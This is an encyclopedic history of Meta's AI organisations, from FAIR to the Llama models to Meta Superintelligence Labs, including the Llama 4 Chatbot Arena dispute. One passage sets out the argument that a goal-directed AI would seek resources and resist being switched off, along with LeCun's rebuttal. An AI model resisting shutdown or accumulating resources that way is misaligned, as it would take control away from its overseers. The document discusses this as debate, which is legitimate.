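# Leadership of Meta's AI efforts from FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

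## Facebook AI Research under Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook in 2004 and is still its chairman and chief executive; Meta lists "overall direction and product strategy" among his responsibilities. The company's AI research laboratory, FAIR, dates from 2013. Meta created a product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) in 2023, and since June 2025 Meta Superintelligence Labs has held all the company's AI model, product and research teams.

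Zuckerberg has the final say on all of this, including whether a head of AI keeps the job, the budget and the computers, because he holds most of Meta's shareholder votes. A Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten, and he owns 90% of the Class B shares, according to Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group. A shareholder resolution in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, on the site of the investors' network PRI, puts his share of the total vote above 61%. Another version of the resolution on the same site puts his economic stake at only 14%. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* lists one vote per share among the proposals at the 2026 annual meeting. Barchart reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals there, which could hardly have passed without Zuckerberg's support.

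An AI model of the kind these teams build is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside it, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next word of a text. The people who build these models can work in a research laboratory or a product group. In a laboratory, scientists choose problems that may take a decade to produce useful results, and they build their reputations by publishing. A product group has release dates, and its managers are responsible for whether anyone uses the result. FAIR began as a laboratory of the first kind, and most of the disputes in its history are about how long it could remain one.

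### The founding, 2013

Facebook already used machine learning to place advertisements and rank posts, but it had no established presence in deep learning, the training of many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto had used deep learning to make a large advance in image recognition, and Google had promptly bought their company. The Conversation described the new laboratory as Zuckerberg's response.

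On an earnings call in October 2013, Zuckerberg told investors that a working group had formed in September. AFP (2013) reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* that the goal was to apply new AI methods to the mass of material users post, to answer their questions and build services that were more natural to use. In December he attended the field's main research conference, where he hosted a reception for leading researchers and spent the rest of his time recruiting.

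Zuckerberg most wanted to hire Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU). At Bell Labs, LeCun had developed the convolutional neural network, a design for processing images that banks used to read cheques. LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook first came to him for advice, and that he answered its job offer with a list of other people to call. When Zuckerberg telephoned, LeCun said he would not leave NYU or New York, and Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun announced his appointment as director on 9 December 2013 in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). He stayed at NYU as a part-time professor, and the laboratory opened with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. Rob Fergus, also of NYU, joined him.

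In April 2024, Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that the company had thought of FAIR as "more of a research group" than a product. He said it expected innovations on the way to general intelligence to improve everything the company made. This is consistent with the company's 2013 account of its aims, which emphasized its services. Zuckerberg promised patience, though he never promised research for its own sake. LeCun told his NYU interviewer that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away".

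### How the laboratory worked

LeCun had, in his phrase, "somewhat of a carte blanche", and he used it to make open research the rule. FAIR published almost all its work and released most of its code and data. *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* points out that openness also served Facebook's interests by letting it influence what other researchers worked on and by attracting talent. Joelle Pineau, a McGill University computer scientist, joined in 2017 to head a new Montreal laboratory. In *A conversation with Dr. Joëlle Pineau* (2017), she called FAIR "an extreme model" of openness.

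In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun defends the policy mainly as a guard against error. In a closed laboratory, he argues, ideas rise through the hierarchy and look wonderful because nobody outside has looked for their flaws. He also says that good scientists refuse jobs where they may not talk about their work, and that managers, who are bad at judging research that may prove useful in twenty years, can at least notice when outsiders cite a paper or adopt a piece of code. He says he modelled FAIR on Bell Labs by hiring the best people, pointing them in a good direction and then not interfering.

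Many of the staff kept university posts. In a July 2018 announcement for Facebook, LeCun named professors at Carnegie Mellon, Washington, Oxford and Berkeley who were joining under this arrangement, and said the company was giving millions in funding to the schools it hired from. Critics saw a brain drain, and the Berkeley professor Ben Recht attacked the dual appointments in a blog post that Axios covered in *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). GeekWire reported LeCun's reply that Facebook put its laboratories near universities so that professors could go on teaching and running research groups. The reply is partly fair, but LeCun himself spent 80% of his time at Facebook, which left about a day a week for his university. Pineau's split was closer to half and half.

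PyTorch is probably the laboratory's most influential product, though it is a software tool that Facebook users never see. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. PyTorch does this automatically, so a researcher can write a new design in ordinary code and start training it. The Decoder lists it first among FAIR's widely used technologies. LeCun credits it, along with Google's TensorFlow and JAX, with much of the field's rapid progress, since people who share tools and code can reproduce and extend each other's work.

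Other results reached users more directly. Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), which Pineau wrote, traces image research from Mask R-CNN (2017), which outlines each object in a picture, to Segment Anything (2023). It also describes a translation programme, No Language Left Behind, and names Wikipedia among the outside partners who could use such work. DINOv2, a vision model from the Paris laboratory, was trained on unlabelled images. Meta (2023) used it with the World Resources Institute to map forests tree by tree across continent-sized areas. The model was trained only on North American forests, but Meta found in its evaluations that the maps were accurate elsewhere too.

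The record with products was patchier. FAIR's techniques helped to tag friends in photographs and to find extremist posts. But M, a text assistant that Facebook launched in 2015, leaned on human workers behind the scenes, reached only a small number of people in California, and closed in January 2018. LeCun had called the language research behind it FAIR's biggest project, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*

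### Who ran it after 2018

M closed in the same month that Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, as vice president of AI. Pesenti took charge of both FAIR and Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI into the News Feed and other products. Quartz reported that he was replacing LeCun. LeCun objected that the post was new, that Pesenti was not succeeding him as FAIR's director, and that the management changes had happened months earlier. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists him as founding director from 2013 to 2017 and chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, which fits his account.

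From 2018, LeCun kept control of FAIR's research direction, while Pesenti ran daily operations. LeCun reported to Pesenti, who reported to the chief technology officer. LeCun told Quartz he was "quite happy" to give up managing more than a hundred researchers, and years later he said he "kind of hated being a director" (*Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*). He did not run any of the product teams or lead the later generative AI group, which took over the Llama language models from FAIR.

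Pesenti's central organisation lasted until June 2022. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said in Meta (2022) that centralisation had made it hard to build AI deeply into products, and that Pesenti himself had drawn up the plan to hand most of the teams to the product groups. Pesenti then left, and FAIR moved into Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division. FAIR's mission officially stayed the same, and Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun led it. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) noted that a new team of AI leads from across the company would also report to Pineau. According to TechLife's *Meta AI's Strategic Transformation*, LeCun said that Pineau and Bordes managed the work while he helped with strategy.

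Accounts differ on when Pineau took charge. Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025) dates her leadership of the division from 2023, which suggests that she shared the job before holding it alone. FAIR released the first Llama model in February 2023, and its researchers won best-paper awards at several conferences that year. Also in 2023, Meta set up the product group that would later displace FAIR.

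*Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) gives the fullest history of what followed. Many researchers left after FAIR moved into Reality Labs. In January 2024, Meta combined FAIR and the generative AI team into a single group, a change one former FAIR leader called a "blow". FAIR now came under Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would not comment on that.

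Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years, and wrote that it was "time to create space for others". LeCun filled in as head. One former employee told Goldman that the laboratory was "dying a slow death", while LeCun called the moment "a new beginning" and said the product group's existence freed FAIR for long-range work. Goldman's seven sources had all left the company, and some were anonymous, so negative accounts are to be expected. FAIR still had around 1,000 employees, up from roughly 100 in early 2018, but it had lost priority, and the departures and reorganisations support the critics on this point. Erik Meijer, whose own team Meta had laid off in 2022, told Goldman it would be "great if FAIR disappears", because companies that want fundamental research should give the money to universities.

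Meta chose Robert Fergus to succeed Pineau. He had spent five years at Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*.

### LeCun's views

By then LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, openly doubted large language models, the technology on which Meta was spending most heavily. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in a 2025 podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). He explained his reasons at length in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published soon after LeCun left Meta.

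An LLM produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a probability distribution over a finite list. LeCun argues that this method works for language but does not carry over to the physical world, because nobody knows how to write down a usable distribution over every possible next frame of a video. He also thinks intelligence consists largely of search, which means proposing solutions, checking them and keeping the best, whereas a pure LLM only continues the text. When developers patch an LLM's weaknesses with expert-written answers, there are always many rare questions that no expert covered, and on those a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

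LeCun's own concessions provide much of the best reply to his claim about "just" scaling. Developers no longer rely on pure LLMs. They have a model generate many candidate answers and a second component choose among them. LeCun accepts that this is search, though he calls it primitive. A computer can check programs and mathematical proofs, so developers can train the model on rare problems without an expert for each one. These combined systems have gone very far in mathematics and programming. LeCun's claim may still hold, but it is narrower than it sounded in 2025. He has not softened his view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

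What he wants instead is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. Write s(t) for the state of the world at time t and a(t) for an action. The model learns a function f such that

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

With a good f, a machine can plan by setting a target state, trying out sequences of actions inside the model and carrying out the one whose predicted end state is closest to the target. The hard part is choosing what goes into s. LeCun gives the example of a gas, where nobody can track every molecule, but pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law because they leave out the unpredictable details. His proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), tries to learn such summaries from data. An encoder E turns an observation x and a later observation y into summaries E(x) and E(y), and a predictor P learns to predict E(y) from E(x). The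 system never has to reconstruct y in detail. The known danger is collapse, in which E gives the same output for every input, so the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing.

Pineau also forecast a large role for world models in her anniversary essay, so LeCun was not alone in this view. But a critic can answer that LLMs may acquire world models too. LeCun's case for learning from video rests on the hope that a system must learn the structure behind its data to predict it well. Text also has structure behind it, because people write about the world, and he admits he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked there. Video has proved much harder. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*, reports LeCun's estimate that world models may need about a decade to mature, which is a long time for a company to wait while its rivals sell other products.

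LeCun was just as blunt that the fear of AI one day taking control from people was misplaced. He believed that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and isn't necessarily connected to intelligence. In 2013 he told his NYU interviewer that evolution had wired drives into human brains, whereas a robot's builders must give it its goals, including a built-in signal that hurting people is bad. In 2026 he compared future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than their supervisor, and said "we will still be their boss".

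Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, came to believe the danger was serious. The main argument on their side is that a system planning towards almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to seek both, even if it has no desire to dominate anyone. LeCun's world-model planner, which searches for actions that lead to a target state, is close to the textbook case. His answer has to be that engineers will get the built-in goals and signals right. That may turn out to be true, but it is the point in dispute. The comparison with research assistants does little to settle it because, as LeCun himself remarks, the point of training doctoral students is to make them autonomous.

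## The generative AI group and the Llama models

While LeCun was looking a decade ahead to world models, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. It quickly drew an enormous audience. Meta's researchers had been building similar models, but the company had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about turning them into products, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). *The Key People Driving Meta’s Generative AI Work*, by Varnham O'Regan and Huang, describes Meta as "caught flat-footed".

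On 27 February 2023 Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI (the GenAI group). He promised creative tools in the short term and "AI personas" later. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, led the group and reported to Cox, the chief product officer. Researchers with longer-term projects stayed outside it and continued to publish. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, took the reporting line as a sign that Meta wanted the technology in all its products. In April Bosworth said that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending "most" of their time on the new team (Fortune, 2023). The group started with dozens of people from teams across the company, only months after Meta had laid off 13% of its workforce. Later that year Al-Dahle led 551 people.

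Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that the group's job was to bring generative AI into Meta's products and to build the models underneath them. He had expected those products to be mostly social, such as tools that help a business answer its customers, and it wasn't clear to him at first that they would need general intelligence. Two things changed his mind. His engineers had given programming a low priority in Llama 2, because they expected few people to ask for code in WhatsApp, but then found that training on code made a model reason better about other subjects too. Customer service also proved harder than he expected, because a customer often doesn't know what to ask for and the assistant has to work out the goal over several messages. Zuckerberg said Meta's product would be "lame" if a competitor solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, and he concluded that "we've got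 to solve general intelligence".

Meta's products needed a strong general model, but that need alone didn't mean Meta had to build one. On the day Zuckerberg announced his group, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Meta's large stock of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train these models, did give it an unusual advantage if it chose to build one. Zuckerberg told Patel that this was partly luck. Meta had run short of GPUs while trying to catch up with TikTok in short videos, so he ordered enough for that and then doubled the order, without knowing what the extra GPUs would be for.

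### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters, and its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | 1 to 1.4 trillion | FAIR |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion | GenAI group |
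| Llama 3 | April and July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | about 15 trillion | GenAI group |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Scout 109 billion, Maverick 400 billion | Scout 40 trillion, Maverick 22 trillion | GenAI group |

FAIR made the first Llama model. Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card* dates its training to between December 2022 and February 2023, so the work was finished or nearly finished when Meta formed Al-Dahle's group. In a post that Blockchain News summarised, LeCun credited Llama 1 to about a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris and the three later generations to the GenAI group. He said he had not worked directly on any of the models. The handover was gradual, though. Six of the first Llama paper's fourteen authors also signed the second, under the affiliation "GenAI, Meta".

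The first paper, by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, starts from the cost of running a model. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens, and T for the number of tokens the model will later process for its users. By a standard approximation, the arithmetic operations over the model's life come to

6ND (training) + 2NT (use).

Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had worked out which combination of model size and amount of training text gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Their calculation left out the compute needed to run the model after training. For a company with billions of users, that can be the larger amount, and a smaller model reduces it directly. But a small model has to train on far more text to reach the same quality. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should train on about 200 billion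 tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Their 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single GPU and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tests.

Meta intended LLaMA for researchers. The model then leaked online, and developers adopted it because it was free and very good for the time, according to Fortune (2024). LeCun and Pineau pressed for a wide release of its successor. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 for both research and commercial use, with versions tuned for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta held back because the team had not had time to test it properly for harmful behaviour. The paper acknowledges a "large gap" between Llama 2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination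 across academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, it scored 29.9 against 67.0, about what one would expect since the group had given code a low priority.

Meta released the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in April 2024, and the 405-billion-parameter version in July as part of an update called Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team chose a compute-optimal size for the largest model by training many small models and fitting a law in which the optimal number of training tokens grows as the training compute to the power 0.53. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost fifty times that of the largest Llama 2, the law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The team chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

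Meta's engineers trained the smaller models for much longer than was optimal under the law. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scaling the law down to that budget gives about 160 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. A model of that size would probably have been somewhat better, but it would have needed more than twice as much computation per token to run. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta probably uses more computing power to run models, relative to training them, than most other AI companies, because it serves so many people. He said the 70-billion model was still improving when the engineers stopped training it because they wanted the GPUs for experiments towards Llama 4.

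Llama 3 was the group's high point. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on MMLU, ahead of the GPT-4 version the team tested (85.1) and a little behind the newer GPT-4o (89.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.9). It scored 89.0 on HumanEval, up from Llama 2's 29.9, though part of the gain comes from comparing it with a Llama 2 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Outside developers mostly wanted a smaller model, and the 8-billion-parameter version became the most popular. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and Meta itself has stepped back from Llama, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* notes.

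### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta announced four Llama 4 models in April 2025 and released two of them, Scout and Maverick. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout 109 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time, according to LabIndex, so they need little computation for their size. The Llama 3 team had considered this design but rejected it because simpler models are more stable in training. The Llama 2 team had excluded data from Meta's own services from training, whereas *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the sources for Llama 4.

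The models did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts, as The Decoder (2025) reported, although Scout could nominally take in 10 million tokens at once. The dispute that did the most damage concerned Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by an organisation called LMArena. A visitor to the Arena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, so that beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. If models A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the estimated chance that A wins is

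1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores have even odds of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. People vote for the answer they like at a glance, which isn't always the more accurate one.

Meta entered a version of Maverick labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena. It came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's chatty, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta had customised the entry to please human voters and "should have made it clearer". LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which finished below several older competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,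 according to AiNews. The released version ranked 35th when Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again later in April.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its version experimental. But Meta did not tell readers that the score came from a different model from the one they could download.

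Zuckerberg told Patel, without apologising, that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable", and that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top". The released model did not have this tuning, so it ranked lower. He said that optimising for leaderboards had "led us astray" and that Meta would judge its models by how much people valued its assistant. His criticism of the Arena is reasonable, and he could point to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model he admired that also ranked well below the top. But it is a weak excuse for Meta, which had chosen to enter the tuned version. A company's private measure of how much its users value its assistant also gives outsiders no way to compare models.

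Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, made a broader complaint. They found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked, and they counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, against 10 for Google. Every score contains some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes. A company that publishes the highest of N scores is therefore partly publishing its best luck:

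E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k] for any single score s_k.

To check this on the real leaderboard, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The logic is sound, but how much Meta gained is unknown. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private models. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, so it shows that chance can affect scores but is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Their simulation doesn't settle the size either, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own competing models in the Arena, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

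LeCun gave the harshest judgement when he left Meta. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the *Financial Times*, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, a broader claim than the documented substitution on Arena. He also said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI group. There are reasons to be cautious about LeCun's account. He had been at Meta throughout, but he said he had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on the idea that such models are a dead end. However, his description of Zuckerberg's reaction fits what happened to the group over the following months.

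### Behemoth and the end of the group

The dispute over Maverick mattered more because Meta had no stronger model to follow it. Behemoth, with more than 2 trillion parameters, was supposed to be that model. Meta had already trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, a technique called distillation. Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", which implies that Llama 3 had not quite got there. Behemoth was so large that the engineers had to build new infrastructure just to fine-tune it, and Zuckerberg was still wondering how an ordinary developer would use it.

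Behemoth fell behind schedule, and several senior engineers left, according to ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay*. Capital Brief later cited a *New York Times* report that Meta would abandon the model after disappointing tests.

On 27 May 2025, in the week Pineau was due to leave FAIR, Cox split the group in two. Connor Hayes took charge of AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel became joint heads of AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations, which kept the Llama models and the work on reasoning and voice. FAIR remained separate but lost a multimedia team to the new unit. Cox promised each team "more ownership" in a memo obtained by Axios (*Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025). Meta cut no jobs and removed no executives. It gave speed as the reason for the split, much the same reason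 it had given for creating the single group in 2023.

The new structure lasted only a few months. In June Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and brought in Alexandr Wang from outside to lead it. A later reorganisation dissolved AGI Foundations, and Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to what Capital Brief calls strategic initiatives, reporting to Wang. Hayes had already left to run Threads, Meta's text-based social network. In January 2026 Al-Dahle left Meta to become chief technology officer of the rental company Airbnb, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta's Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026).

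## Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman

In April 2025, soon after Llama 4's poor reception, Zuckerberg started asking people outside Meta for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. The two men told this story on a podcast in October 2026, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) gives their account.

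The memo's first principle was "talent density", the idea that a few exceptional researchers will get further than a large staff. Its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg told the podcast that he was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading and was prepared to rebuild the team, and that he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. This account may be simplified, since it comes from the two people with the most to gain from it, in the week they released a model they were proud of. The memo's advice does match what Meta did next.

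Meta first tried to buy the search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but both turned it down. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for 49% of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion, and Wang moved to Meta as part of the deal. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put Wang's cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion.

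Scale sells training data, which its workers write, label and grade, and most of the leading AI developers had been customers. Wang therefore knew a good deal about what Meta's rivals were training on and who worked for them. He had founded Scale in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, which he left without a degree. He had never led the training of a large model. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* that Meta had put someone who was not a computer scientist in charge of all its AI scientists, many of whom had already left.

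### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to staff on 30 June, in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. MSL included Meta's existing teams and a laboratory that would build the next generation of models. Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the whole organisation. Nat Friedman, an investor who had previously run the code-hosting site GitHub for Microsoft, would "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and take charge of AI products and applied research. The memo said he would work out the details of his role with Connor Hayes, then head of AI products. Friedman had already sat on an advisory group at Meta for a year and was a longtime investor in Wang's company, Scale.

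Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Pineau and Al-Dahle had both worked under Cox, so the change removed a layer of management between Zuckerberg and the research.

The memo named eleven new researchers. Seven came from OpenAI, among them Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Jack Rae, from Google DeepMind, had led early work on Chinchilla, the model behind the compute rule that Meta's engineers had disputed in the first Llama paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was losing staff and had reason to exaggerate the offers, but Goldman also heard of packages above that figure, usually spread over several years. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the departures to a burglary.

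Zuckerberg wrote that Llama 4.1 and 4.2 were on the way and that a small group would start parallel research on new models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". Meta had released neither Llama update by April 2026, when it released its first model since hiring Wang. The promise to reach the frontier is the better test of the new laboratory because it came with a rough date.

### A year of reorganisation

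In July 2025 Zuckerberg made Zhao chief scientist of the laboratory, writing that Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one" and that Meta was only formalising the role (Fortune, 2025). Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed the paperwork, and that Meta gave him the title in response, according to The Decoder's summary. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that Zhao had co-founded the laboratory and led its science from the start, which does not rule out the sources' account. LeCun kept his title of chief AI scientist, so for some months Meta had two chief scientists.

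In August Wang divided MSL into four groups:

- TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), which trains the large language models and which Wang leads himself, according to Capital Brief
- FAIR, for longer-term research
- products and applied research, under Friedman
- infrastructure

All the group leaders, including Friedman, reported to Wang, as did Zhao, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025). The term "co-led" therefore overstates how equal Wang and Friedman were. The Information still used it in January 2026, when its organisation chart showed nearly 30 people reporting directly to Wang. Wang conceded in his email to staff that reorganisations are disruptive but argued that this one would bring "more velocity over the long term".

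Meta stopped hiring at about the same time. It described the pause in an internal memo as temporary while it planned its 2026 budget after a year of "significant change and growth", according to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The pause makes some sense after so much hiring, but it looked worse because several of the new recruits had already resigned.

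In October, Wang told employees that Meta was eliminating more than 600 jobs in the research, product and infrastructure groups. TBD Lab lost nobody, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) noted, and Meta kept recruiting for it. Wang's reasoning was the same as in his first memo to Zuckerberg. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more responsibility. Laid-off employees could apply for other jobs at Meta. Five days after the cuts, the company moved Vishal Shah, who had run its virtual-reality "metaverse" project for four years, to lead AI products under Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025).

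FAIR ended up as a junior partner. In August, Wang had said that MSL would scale up many of FAIR's ideas in TBD Lab's training runs. That role was useful, but it gave FAIR far less freedom than LeCun had enjoyed in 2013.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He left mainly because he wanted to build world models, and Meta had just reorganised around large language models. Authority was also a factor. The reorganisation had briefly made Wang his boss, and LeCun told the *Financial Times* that you "certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do". He predicted that many more people would leave, according to Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'*.

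Some researchers left. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, went to OpenAI after seven months. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, left TBD Lab in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new assistant. But Meta also kept hiring strong researchers. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz came from OpenAI in August 2026 to work directly under Wang. People at this level now move between rival laboratories every year or two, so a few departures are weak evidence about any one manager.

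The shortest appointment was in safety. In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses and builds safeguards for them. One of them, the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, became vice president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *'The goal is not to replace humans'*). She and Bo Li were to report to Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo to Fergus at FAIR. In early October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue, which would include Song. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that MSL remained focused on safety and alignment, and it does have another team for this, TBA ("To Be Aligned"), which Wang set up. Still, losing a whole group of security specialists within four months is a bad sign for a company that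 had just released an AI agent to millions of people.

Wang was still chief AI officer in late November 2026, when *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered his essay on the risk of losing control of AI. Friedman's position in December is less clear. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described him as an MSL executive, and Fergus as head of FAIR, in late June. Meta has announced no successor to either man, or to Zhao as chief scientist.

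### The Muse models

TBD Lab has about 100 researchers. They work in a part of Meta's headquarters that people need a special badge to enter, and employees from other teams have tried to sneak in. Wang and Zuckerberg both have offices there. According to Fortune, Wang has described the team as "smaller and more talent dense" than its competitors, which he thought were about ten times bigger.

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the June memo. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending. The fullest account of its development is the Financial Times' June 2026 profile *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, which draws on current and former employees. Wang said his team had developed the model "from scratch", but the newspaper's sources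 said that the team had trouble writing entirely new training software and used some of Llama 4's code and datasets. This annoyed people who had worked on Llama. The team also used other developers' open models in training, including Chinese ones.

Muse Spark is some evidence for Wang's first principle, since a small group produced a respectable model quickly. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the group had not really started from scratch.

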